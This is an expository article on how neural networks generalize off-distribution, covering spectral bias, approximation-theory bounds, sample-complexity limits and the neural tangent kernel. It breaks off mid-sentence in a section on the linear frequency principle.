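# What spectral bias and approximation theory predict about how neural networks generalize off-distribution

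## What it means for a network to generalize off-distribution

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic units and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights determine which function the network computes, and training is the search for a good setting of them. A trained network generalizes if it gives correct outputs for inputs absent from its training data. It generalizes off-distribution if it does so for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs, such as scans from another hospital or weather from a warmer decade.

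Training searches for weights that reduce the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. For numerical outputs, the loss is usually the average squared difference. Gradient descent, the standard search method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The aim is to match the target function, the true relation between inputs and outputs. But the loss depends on the target function only at the training examples, and no step of gradient descent uses any other input.

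Developers usually check a trained network on examples held back from training. This check is sound if the held-back examples and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Classical learning theory rests on this assumption, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The assumption fails off-distribution. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the error under a new distribution as the error under the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution, which classical theory does not control. Zhao gives three reasons why a network with tiny training error may still fail. The new inputs may lie outside the range of the training data, the true rule may have changed, or the network may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that worked only in the training data. A changed rule causes errors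 in any predictor built on old data. The other two failures depend on how networks fit functions, which theory can help explain.

The support of the training data is the region of input space where training inputs can occur, and predicting on inputs outside it is called extrapolation. If a network's only input is a temperature and its training temperatures ranged from −10 to 35 degrees, a prediction at 41 degrees is an extrapolation.

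Frequency is how fast a function's output oscillates as its input changes. The wave sin(x) rises and falls once while x goes from 0 to about 6.28, and sin(10x) does so ten times over the same range. A few measurements are enough to sketch the slow wave but can miss the fast one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish the frequency of the function, which is the sense used here, from the frequencies within an input. A photograph of a picket fence has a lot of fine detail, but a classifier that still outputs "fence" after any small change to the pixels is a low-frequency function. If the classifier has strong high-frequency parts, a small change to one pixel can change its output. Spectral bias is the tendency of gradient training to fit the low-frequency parts of the target first. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a network is trained on sin(x) + sin(2x),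 and its output looks like sin(x) early on and includes the faster wave later.

### Three kinds of shift

In the mildest kind of shift, familiar inputs appear in new proportions. Suppose a bird-identification app was trained on photographs from all over a country, and its users now live beside a marsh. Every species was in the training data, but herons have become common. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) notes that guarantees exist for this kind of shift as long as no input has become too many times more frequent than before. Say herons make up 2% of the training photographs and the app gets half of them wrong but makes no other errors, so its error rate is 1%. At the marsh, 40% of photographs show herons, twenty times the old share, and the error rate is 20%. This is the most that a twentyfold change in proportions could raise a 1% error rate. *Contextures* (2025),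 a theory of how networks form internal representations, considers only this kind of shift and holds that this is enough for large pretrained models.

Forecasting record-breaking weather requires a model to go beyond its training range. A heatwave in the top 5% has many precedents in a few decades of data, but a record has none. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviews 73 studies, of which only a handful address records explicitly. In one, the researchers identified every location where the weather of 2018 or 2020 exceeded the record of the training period. The learned models mostly beat the leading European physics-based model across all forecasts, but the physics-based model did better on the records. The researchers attributed this to the learned models' limited ability to extrapolate.

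*Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that reading. A single best-guess forecast averages over possible outcomes, so it will tend to fall short of the most extreme ones whether or not the model can extrapolate. A fairer test is whether a forecast gives the record a meaningful probability, and the paper's results for probabilistic AI forecasts challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. Some of the disagreement may also be about where the training distribution's support ends. A temperature that would set a record in London is ordinary on a July afternoon in Baghdad, so a network trained on global data has been trained on many such temperatures, but never in combination with London's latitude and coastline.

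London at Baghdad's temperature is an example of familiar parts in a new combination. So is a twenty-digit sum for a program that learned addition from sums of up to five digits, because every digit is familiar. Netanyahu and colleagues define this case as one in which each component of the input lies within the range that training covered, but the components together need not. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of networks that predict how a scene changes after an action, warns that predictors that agree everywhere on the training support may disagree on new combinations, so training accuracy cannot show which of them training has produced.

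A new combination is formally a special case of an input outside the support, and some inputs that are outside the support for other reasons can be redescribed as new combinations. Netanyahu and colleagues consider a robot arm that must reach a goal farther away than any in training. They describe the new goal as an old goal plus a displacement, chosen so that both appeared in training but never together. This turns a problem of range into a problem of combination, which their method can solve if the target function has a suitable product structure and training covered enough of the other pairings. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on how the input is described, so a forecaster has to choose a description before classifying the shift.

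### What a network can represent, and what training selects

Predicting how a network generalizes off-distribution depends on which functions it can represent under some setting of its weights, and which one training selects among those that fit the data. Approximation theory addresses the first question, and spectral bias is a claim about the second.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones. These networks can therefore represent both useless memorization and useful rules, so knowing what they can represent isn't enough to predict which one a training run will produce.

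Training can favor some solutions over others even when the loss does not. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the clearest known case, linear regression with at least as many coefficients as data points. Many solutions fit the data exactly, and gradient descent provably arrives at the one with the smallest coefficients, although no term in the loss rewards small coefficients. Researchers suspect that training has similar biases in deep networks, and tend to describe them as biases toward simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the usual inference that a simple function will therefore have low error on new data. They know of no theorem that connects the two for an individual function, so the inference depends on an assumption about the world. The objection also applies to spectral bias. If training favors slowly varying functions, one can predict that a network will vary slowly beyond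 its data, but this does not show that the target will too.

### Why the training data cannot settle it

Suppose a function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range, and its values at 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. These three values don't determine its value at 0. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count about 288 quintillion functions that fit the known points, divided evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would predict 0, which is correct if the function is x. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits the known points, because the product is zero there, and it gives 9 at 0. Experience with earlier functions helps only if one assumes that the new function resembles them, and that assumption must also come from somewhere. Any prediction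 therefore depends on a preference that doesn't come from the data, called an inductive bias.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example closer to practice. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and every training photograph happens to have a red pixel in the top-left corner. One rule outputs the correct animal, and another outputs the correct animal if the corner pixel is red and the opposite if it is yellow. Both rules fit all the training photographs, and a network can represent either about as easily. Nobody expects the network to learn the reversing rule. That confidence is surely justified, but it comes from beliefs about which rule training tends to produce, since the photographs support both equally.

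Zhao gives the general proof. It uses a region where training inputs never occur but some future inputs will, and two worlds whose true labels are opposite in that region and the same everywhere else. Both worlds generate the same training data, so a learner ends up with the same network in both, and in at least one of them the network is wrong in that region.

A fair objection is that most of those 288 quintillion functions are jumbles that no one would meet in nature, and that an assumption of smoothness clears them away. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a result that survives the objection, because it needs only two candidate processes and both can be smooth. Suppose the candidates differ by at most e on the training window, where e is a root-mean-square gap that gives more weight to places where training inputs are common. There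 are n measurements, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. A test is any procedure that takes the measurements and names one of the candidates. Then no test is right for both candidates with probability above

Φ(√n · e / (2s)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. ("For both" matters: a test that always names the first candidate is never wrong when the first is true and never right when the second is.)

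To prove this, it is enough to bound the average of the two success rates, because the worse one cannot exceed it. With the inputs fixed, each candidate predicts a list of n numbers, and the data are one of the two lists plus noise. The best possible test picks the list nearer to the data, and its success rate is Φ(d/(2s)), where d is the distance between the lists. When the inputs vary, d² averages at most n·e². The success rate rises more and more slowly as d² grows, so variation in d² cannot raise the average success rate above the stated ceiling.

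If e = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the ceiling is about 60% with 100 measurements, which is close to chance. With 10,000 it is about 99%, so the bound no longer rules out much. More data therefore helps as long as the candidates differ somewhere on the window. If they coincide there exactly, e is zero and the ceiling stays at 50% for any number of measurements. This happens, for example, when one function is zero everywhere and the other is zero up to the edge of the window and increases from there.

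Cross-validation and held-out loss count as tests in this sense when their data come from the window, so the ceiling applies to them too. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that a test will pick the right candidate. Aguilar and colleagues concede that the bound imposes no limit in their own sine-wave experiments, yet cross-validation still picked a wrong candidate in nearly a fifth of the trials.

Measurements from outside the window distinguish the candidates far better. If the gap between the candidates grows to 0.5 just outside the window, the best test needs only four measurements there, with the same noise, to be right 99% of the time. Without such measurements, the choice depends on the assumptions the developers built in, knowingly or not, through the architecture, input format and training method.

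### What a useful forecast would contain

Theory has the best chance of predicting the form of the output, such as whether a network's curve levels off or continues in a straight line beyond the training range, or whether a classifier drifts toward one default answer. These behaviors depend on the network and its training, and one can sometimes predict them without knowing the target.

The size of the error also depends on the target. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines a measure of how much error is possible. Among all models in a class that agree perfectly on the training support, it is the largest disagreement on any input within a given distance of that support. The disagreement is zero at distance zero and grows with distance, at a rate that depends on the class. For networks with unrestricted weights, it would presumably rise sharply almost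 at once, by the same counting argument as before, so the measure is informative only when something narrows the class.

A forecast should also cover whether anyone would notice the failure. Two weather models can make the same best guess, but if one gives a record heatwave a 10% chance and the other rules it out, only users of the first get any warning. Zhao describes systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person, and a recent line of theory in which the learner sees unlabeled inputs from the new distribution and must either return a predictor with low error or reject them. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of failure, though. An unfamiliar yellow pixel in the corner doesn't affect a network that ignores corners, and a detector that checks digits one at a time would miss a twenty-digit sum because each digit is familiar.

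## What approximation theorems guarantee, and where the guarantee ends

Approximation theory is the study of how closely one family of functions can match another. For neural networks, it concerns whether some setting of the weights brings the network close to the target function, and how many weights this takes. Its theorems are certain wherever their conditions hold. One common condition is that inputs stay within a fixed region, but off-distribution inputs may fall outside it.

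The simplest networks in these theorems have one hidden layer. Each unit in the layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units:

g(x) = y₁ρ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + yₙρ(aₙ·x + bₙ),

where n is the number of units and ρ is the activation function. Common choices for ρ are a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

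### The universal approximation theorem

The universal approximation theorem concerns continuous functions on a closed and bounded region of input space, such as a cube including its faces. If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any such function and any tolerance above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the region. *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function* (Neufeld and Schmocker, 2024) traces the theorem's history. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues independently proved it for sigmoids in 1989. Hornik then extended it to all continuous, bounded and non-constant activation functions, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues, among others, extended it to non-polynomial ones, which include ReLU. Polynomials have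 to be excluded because they limit what the network can compute. With a cubic activation function, for example, the network's output is always a polynomial of degree at most three, however many units it has.

*Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) gives a short proof that ReLU networks with one input can approximate any target on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The proof divides the interval into T equal pieces and joins the target's values at the division points with straight lines. The resulting curve is within 1/T of the target everywhere. A ReLU network can reproduce the curve exactly by starting from the value at 0 and using one unit that switches on at each division point, with a weight equal to the change in slope there. A hundred units therefore bring the error down to at most 0.01.

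The region has to be closed as well as bounded. The function 1/x is continuous on the interval 0 < x ≤ 1, but it grows without limit near 0. A network with a continuous activation function stays bounded on that interval, so its error has no upper bound.

The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist. It does not specify how many units are needed or how to find the weights, and it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find them. The one-dimensional proof derived the weights from the target's exact values at 101 evenly spaced points, but a training run has only its examples, which can fall anywhere.

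### How many weights a given accuracy takes

The approximation rate is how fast the best achievable error falls as the network grows. It depends on the number of inputs, d, and on how smooth the target is. Yarotsky considers targets on the d-dimensional unit cube whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. A deep ReLU network can come within e of any such target, at every point of the cube, with about

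e^(−d/s)

weights, times a constant and a factor that grows like log(1/e). For e = 0.01 and s = 2, the formula gives 100 with two inputs and 10¹⁰ with ten.

The exponent comes from counting grid points. If we divide each side of the cube into N intervals and replace the target near each grid point with its Taylor polynomial of degree s − 1, the error shrinks like N^(−s). To reach an error of e, N must be about e^(−1/s), so a d-dimensional grid needs about N^d = e^(−d/s) points.

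The network then has to compute polynomials, which requires multiplication, but ReLU networks can only compute piecewise linear functions. Yarotsky approximates products using squares, through the identity xy = ((x+y)² − x² − y²)/2, and approximates squares using a tooth-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function to its own output doubles the number of teeth. Subtracting suitably scaled versions of the resulting functions from x gives an approximation to x² whose error falls fourfold with each application and is at most 1/4096 after five. A network with a fixed number of layers can't reduce the error as efficiently. To approximate x², or any other curved target with continuous second derivatives, to within an error of e, its number of units has to grow at least as fast as some power of 1/e.

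The constant omitted from e^(−d/s) can be enormous. The formula in Yarotsky's proof gives a grid of 41 points per side for the two-input example, or about 1,700 points in total. For the ten-input example, it gives 3,201 points per side, or about 10³⁵ in total.

A better construction might need far fewer weights. If the weights must vary continuously with the target, every architecture needs at least a constant times e^(−d/s) weights. Without that requirement, Yarotsky's general lower bound has the exponent d/(2s), which gives 10⁵ instead of 10¹⁰ in the ten-input example, again before constants. These lower bounds apply to architectures that must handle every target in the class, so an individual target can need far fewer weights. For example, if a function of ten inputs is a sum of ten smooth functions of one input each, ten small networks with an error of 0.001 each can approximate it, and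 by the same formula they need about 300 weights in total.

Andrew Barron proved a bound in 1993 in which the number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. It measures the difficulty of a target by its frequencies. The Fourier transform breaks a function into waves, each with its own frequency and amplitude. Multiply each amplitude by its frequency, add up the products, and call the total C. If C is finite and the inputs lie in a ball of radius r, then some network with n sigmoid units has a mean squared error of at most

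(2rC)² / n.

Barron's proof expresses the target as an average over infinitely many sigmoid units whose height is limited by C. Averaging n of these units, drawn at random, approximates the target with a squared error proportional to 1/n, in any number of dimensions.

For the wave sin(kx), C equals k. With r = 1, the bound for sin(5x) is 100/n, so 10,000 units are enough for a squared error of 0.01. Doubling the frequency to sin(10x) raises the bound to 400/n, which quadruples the number of units to 40,000 for the same error. This bound relates frequency to network size, whereas spectral bias concerns the order in which training fits the parts of a target.

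Barron's bound can also be very loose. Joining the values of sin(5x) at 13 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 with straight lines takes only 12 ReLU units and gives a squared error below 0.01. Doubling the frequency to sin(10x) only doubles the number of units this method needs, to 24. The bound is most useful for targets with many inputs, where a grid would need too many points, provided that C is moderate. But C may itself grow quickly with the number of inputs.

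Barron's bound covers the average error under a chosen distribution of inputs within the ball. It holds for any such distribution, but the network that achieves it can depend on the choice, so the bound doesn't guarantee the error of a network fitted under one distribution and used under another. Yarotsky's bound does carry over to a new distribution, as long as the inputs stay inside the cube, because an error of at most e at every point is also at most e on average.

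### Outside the bounded region

Yarotsky's network for x² shows that accuracy inside a region doesn't guarantee accuracy outside it. With five applications of the tooth function, the network is within 0.00025 of x² from 0 to 1. Outside that interval the tooth function outputs zero, so the network subtracts nothing from x and returns x itself. At x = 3 it outputs 3 instead of 9.

The usual theorems allow errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input, as van Nuland (2023) points out in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*. Van Nuland shows that a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin, to within any fixed tolerance over the whole input space. The activation function can be any continuous, nonlinear curve that approaches a straight line on each side, as ReLU and sigmoids do.

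With two or more inputs, a hidden unit varies in only one direction, so its graph is a ridge or step that extends forever. No finite sum of such units fades to zero in every direction unless it is zero everywhere. But for two inputs, van Nuland averages ridges at many evenly spaced angles. The ridges all overlap near the center, while a distant point lies on only a few of them, so the average there is small and can be made as small as one likes by adding more angles.

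Neural networks cannot approximate sin x or e^x to arbitrary accuracy over the whole real line unless the activation function is tailored to the target. As x grows, every unit in a sigmoid network approaches a constant, and so does the network's output. A ReLU network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces, so its output is a straight line beyond the last bend. Because sin x keeps returning to 1 and −1, any constant is off by at least 1 somewhere, and the error of a sloped line grows without limit. Neither kind of network can therefore have a smaller worst error on sin x than one that outputs zero everywhere. For e^x the error has no upper limit, because the exponential outgrows every constant and every line. Adding units, layers or training data does not change this. A network with a sine activation function represents sin x exactly with a single unit, but its builder has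 to suspect that the target is periodic.

For bounded activation functions that level off at both ends, van Nuland works out exactly which functions networks can approximate across the whole input space. If the two ends level off at different heights, as they do for a sigmoid, two wide enough hidden layers can approximate everything that more layers can. All of these functions can be approximated by sums of products of sigmoids, with each sigmoid varying in one direction. With more than one input, a single hidden layer is not enough. For any distance D, there is a two-layer network that no one-layer network can match to within D everywhere. One example is a smoothed logical AND, which is high only when both of its inputs are high. A second layer can therefore help far from the origin.

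Neufeld and Schmocker instead prove a theorem that lets the error grow like a power of the distance from the origin. Networks can approximate sin x under this looser standard, but they don't have to reproduce the wave far from the origin. If the permitted error is 0.01 × (1 + |x|), for example, a network can output zero wherever |x| is at least 99, because the permitted error there is at least 1, the wave's amplitude. Networks still can't approximate the exponential function under this standard, because it grows faster than any power of x.

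### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Limiting how fast the target function can change can give a firmer guarantee outside the region. A function's Lipschitz constant is its largest ratio of output change to input change. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3.

Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, show that for any target with Lipschitz constant L, there is a ReLU network whose error at an input x is at most

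e + L · dist(x).

Here e bounds the error on the unit cube, and dist(x) is the ℓ1 distance from x to the cube, which is the sum of how far each coordinate lies outside [0, 1]. L is also defined using ℓ1 distance. The network interpolates the target on a grid with n intervals per side. It has at most 18d(n+1)^d nonzero weights, and e is Ld/(2n).

The network's first layer replaces every input coordinate below 0 with 0 and every coordinate above 1 with 1. An input x outside the cube therefore gets the same output as p, the nearest point of the cube. The error at x is at most e + L · dist(x), because the network's error at p is at most e and the target changes by at most L · dist(x) between p and x.

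Without the clamp, the network's output may also change between p and x. If the network also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the triangle inequality bounds its error by e + 2L · dist(x). For example, if L = 3, e = 0.05, and the input lies 2 units outside the cube, the clamped network's error is at most 6.05 and the unclamped network's is at most 12.05. The unclamped network's error can reach about 12 if the target rises at slope 3 outside the cube while the network falls at slope 3.

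No predictor can guarantee an error below L · dist(x) for every such target, by the same reasoning as in Zhao's proof with two worlds. Suppose two targets equal the same constant on the cube, but outside it one increases at slope L and the other decreases at slope L. They are then 2L · dist(x) apart at x, so any prediction is wrong by at least L · dist(x) for one of them. The clamped network stays constant outside the cube, so its prediction is halfway between the two targets.

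To use the bound, one has to know L for the target everywhere, not just inside the cube. The paper's formal corollary places a condition on the target only inside the cube, but the proof also needs it outside, because a target that is gentle inside the cube and steep outside would break the bound. Noise-free training data can give a lower limit on L but never an upper one. Even when L is known, the bound soon becomes too weak to be of much use as inputs move away from the cube. With one input and L = 3, the target varies by at most 3 between 0 and 1, but two units outside that interval the bound permits an error twice that size.

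Accuracy on the cube also doesn't guarantee that the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Standard constructions join their pieces with short, very steep segments. For one such construction, the best bound Hong and Kratsios give on this constant is L(n+1)^d(2d+1)d, which is 1,210 times the target's constant when d = 2 and n = 10. They avoid the steep segments by cutting the cube into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) in a particular pattern and interpolating linearly on each. Their network is never steeper than the target. Ordinary training includes neither this pattern nor the clamp, and trained ReLU networks tend to extrapolate linearly beyond their training data.

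### Representing a function and learning it from samples

All of these constructions assume that the target is known, but a training run has only samples of it. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) consider all targets that networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α) at every point of the unit cube, where a larger α means that fewer weights are needed for a given accuracy. They prove that, however large α is, no algorithm that works from m samples, including gradient descent, can guarantee for the whole class that the largest error over the cube falls faster than m^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and α = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes about three times as many weights, but at that rate it takes 10¹⁰ times as many samples.

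Depth makes matters worse. For networks with at most ℓ layers (ℓ being 3 or more) and weights below a fixed size, the best achievable exponent is

(1/d) · α / (⌊ℓ/2⌋ + α),

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is half of ℓ, rounded down. With α = 2, this is two thirds of 1/d for three layers and one third of 1/d for nine. If depth is unlimited, it is zero, and no power of m describes the progress that an algorithm can guarantee. Deeper networks can represent more functions, so the same samples leave more candidates standing.

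Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, turn the limit into explicit numbers. Suppose one knows only that the target is itself a ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers of at most 3d units, and no weight larger than c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input, any algorithm needs at least

2^d · c^(dℓ) · (3d)^(d(ℓ−2))

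samples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a network has only around ten thousand weights. The limit still applies if the algorithm chooses each sample point in light of the earlier results.

The number of samples needed is so large because networks can produce narrow spikes. Each layer can multiply the slope produced by the layer before it, so a deep network can be extremely steep even with modest weights. If slopes can reach S, a spike of height h needs a base only 2h/S wide, and roughly (S/2h)^d separate spikes fit inside the cube, where d is the number of inputs. An algorithm with fewer samples than that leaves at least one place unchecked, and cannot distinguish a flat target from one with a spike there. Because the greatest possible slope grows exponentially with depth, the number of samples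 needed grows exponentially with both depth and the number of inputs.

Average error is much easier to control, because each spike takes up very little of the cube. Berner and colleagues note that controlling average error requires the number of samples to grow only polynomially with d. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that when α is large, some algorithm achieves a root-mean-square error that falls almost as fast as m^(−1/2), whatever the number of inputs. That algorithm may take impractically long to run.

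A held-out test measures average error under the training distribution. If future inputs may concentrate anywhere in the cube, the largest error matters instead, and it can far exceed the average even in an easy case. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), with x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19. A new distribution concentrated around the worst point would raise the average error almost 68-fold, even with every input inside the range of the training data.

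Most real targets probably don't have a spike hidden between the samples. This is consistent with the theorems, which apply only when one knows nothing about the target except that networks can represent or approximate it. If one also knows that the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, then m exact samples determine it everywhere, including outside the region they came from. A developer who knew this could fit the polynomial directly and copy it into a network. Berner and colleagues point out that this would be very different from how people use deep learning, since most of the weights would be fixed in advance. Weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights during training, does not replace such knowledge. Grohs and Voigtlaender find that their limits essentially remain when it is included.

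### What the theorems forecast

The theorems let us predict some failures without knowing anything about the training run. If a target oscillates forever between the same two values, a network with ordinary activation functions will eventually stop matching it, and its worst error will be at least half the difference between those values. If all we know about a target outside the cube is its Lipschitz constant L, we can't guarantee an error below L times the distance from the cube. These are worst-case limits, and the error on a particular target at a particular input may be much smaller.

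The theorems can't be used to predict which function a training run will produce. Suppose we add one ReLU unit that switches on at x = 1 to the hundred-unit network that joins up a target's values between 0 and 1. The new unit outputs zero for every x up to 1, so its output weight, w, doesn't affect the training loss or the error at any point from 0 to 1. Beyond 1, the unit adds w(x − 1) to the output, so at x = 2 the network with w = 50 outputs 50 more than the network with w = 0. The value of w therefore depends on how the developer sets up and trains the network. Plain gradient descent, for example, leaves w at its starting value because changing w doesn't change the training loss.

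## Why training fits low frequencies first

Gradient descent tends to find low-frequency functions among those that fit the data. This tendency, called spectral bias, is its best-documented preference. Two research groups reported it within weeks of each other in mid-2018, and researchers soon proposed an explanation based on the theory of very wide networks.

### The experiments of 2018

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) added together ten sine waves with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit the sum at 200 evenly spaced points, and tracked how much of each wave the network's output contained. The slow waves appeared first and the fast ones last. The network still fitted the slow waves first in a second version, where the amplitudes rose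 from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest.

When the weights of a trained network were nudged in random directions, high frequencies faded from its output much sooner than low ones. The paper concludes that high frequencies need finely tuned weights, and that only a small share of all weight settings produces them.

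In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) trained a network on 600 points from the function sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. The network fitted the main frequencies in order from low to high, even though the higher-frequency waves were larger. Xu and colleagues named this the frequency principle and saw it in networks with one to tens of hidden layers, with ReLU and with tanh (an S-shaped activation function). They also saw it with plain gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each step from a small batch of examples) and Adam (which also adapts the step size for each weight).

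Frequencies are harder to measure for image classifiers. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each, so a grid with only two values per pixel would need 2^784 points. Xu and colleagues instead measured frequencies along the direction in which the training images vary most. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they projected 10,000 images onto this direction and compared the frequencies of the labels with those of the network's outputs. Low frequencies dominated the labels in both datasets, and the networks matched them first.

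Testing a single direction leaves the others unchecked, so in 2019 Xu and colleagues added a test that covers all directions at once. They averaged the labels of nearby images to get a smooth part, treated the remainder as the high-frequency part, and split the network's outputs the same way. The error in the smooth part fell much faster, including in VGG16, a widely used image network.

Rahaman and colleagues took MNIST images of two digits and added a wave to the labels that rises and falls with the overall brightness of the image. A low-frequency wave hurt performance on held-out images because the network fitted it right away. A high-frequency wave barely affected the best score because the network learned the digits first. The held-out loss dipped, then rose once the network began to fit the wave. This helps explain why early stopping, which means ending training before the training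 loss reaches its minimum, protects against noisy labels.

### A kernel that fixes the speed of learning

The explanation starts with a single step of gradient descent. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which the output changes as each weight increases. Let eᵢ be the error at training input xᵢ, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. A step of size η changes the weights by −η times the sum of eᵢ∇f(xᵢ) over the training inputs. If the step is small, the output at any input x then changes by

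−η · [e₁K(x, x₁) + … + eₙK(x, xₙ)], where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. K is large for two inputs when the same weights affect their outputs in the same way, so a training step on one input also changes the output at the other.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, K stays constant throughout training and depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the scale of its initial weights.

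With K constant, two training inputs are enough to show where the bias comes from. Suppose K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. If both errors are +1, the corrections reinforce each other and both errors shrink at rate 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the errors are +1 and −1, the corrections nearly cancel and the rate is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Any pair of errors is the sum of a shared part and an opposite part, and the shared part shrinks at nine times the rate. For neighboring inputs, the shared part is the error that varies slowly from one input to the next, while the opposite part varies quickly.

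With n training inputs, the values of K form an n-by-n table, and any list of errors splits into n patterns, called eigenvectors, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scale factor λ of a pattern is its eigenvalue. If the error contains an amount c of this pattern, each training step multiplies c by 1 − ηλ. After many small steps this becomes

c(t) = c(0) · exp(−λt),

where t is the step size times the number of steps. Each pattern shrinks at its own speed, regardless of the others. When the training inputs fill a continuous region, the patterns become functions of the input, called eigenfunctions.

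### Why frequency 10 takes 100 times as long

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. By symmetry, K depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenfunctions are sines and cosines. For a two-layer ReLU network, the eigenvalue for frequency k falls like 1/k². This rate comes from the corner in the ReLU curve, which gives the kernel a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. When a curve with such a peak is written as a sum of sines and cosines, their amplitudes fall like 1/k².

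If λ = 1/k², the error at frequency k takes about 3k² units of time to fall to 5% of its starting size. That is 3 units for frequency 1 and 300 for frequency 10. When the frequency-1 error has fallen to 5%, the frequency-10 error is still at 97%.

Basri and colleagues tested this by measuring how long networks took to fit a single wave to within 5%. The time grew as k^1.94 for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, in which some connections skip layers. They scaled the predicted curves to match the measurements, so the agreement is in the exponent, not the absolute time.

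Their calculation also revealed an exception for two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden units lack the constant normally added to their inputs. On the circle, such a network cannot represent cos(3θ), although it can learn the faster wave cos(4θ). This is because ReLU(z) equals half of z + |z|. The z part is a wave of frequency 1, while |z| has the same value at opposite points and so contains only even frequencies. When Basri and colleagues fitted such a network to 51 samples of cos(3θ), it matched them all by combining even frequencies but was badly wrong between the samples. Restoring the constants removes the problem. The order of learning therefore follows the eigenvalues, and frequency predicts these well only for suitable architectures.

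Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) dropped the fixed-kernel assumption and proved a weaker result for networks of any depth. Early in training with squared loss, frequencies above a cutoff q account for at most a share C/q^m of the rate at which the loss changes. The exponent m is 1 for ReLU and can be arbitrarily large for smooth activation functions such as tanh. *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of bound to neural networks that run on quantum computers. The constant C depends on the initial weights and the training time, and it may be large. These theorems therefore show that sufficiently high frequencies contribute little to the change in loss, but not that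 a network will fit frequency 1 before frequency 10.

### What selects the function between data points

The order of learning concerns errors at the training inputs, all of which a large enough network can remove if it trains for long enough. Predicting the network's output at other inputs requires more than this order. *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Xu and Luo, 2019) makes such predictions with a model called the linear frequency principle model. In it, each frequency ξ in the network's output changes at a rate proportional to the product of γ(ξ), which falls as ξ rises, and the strength of that frequency in the errors at the training points.

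Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*, describe where this process ends. Among all functions h that fit the training data exactly, training arrives at the one with the smallest value of

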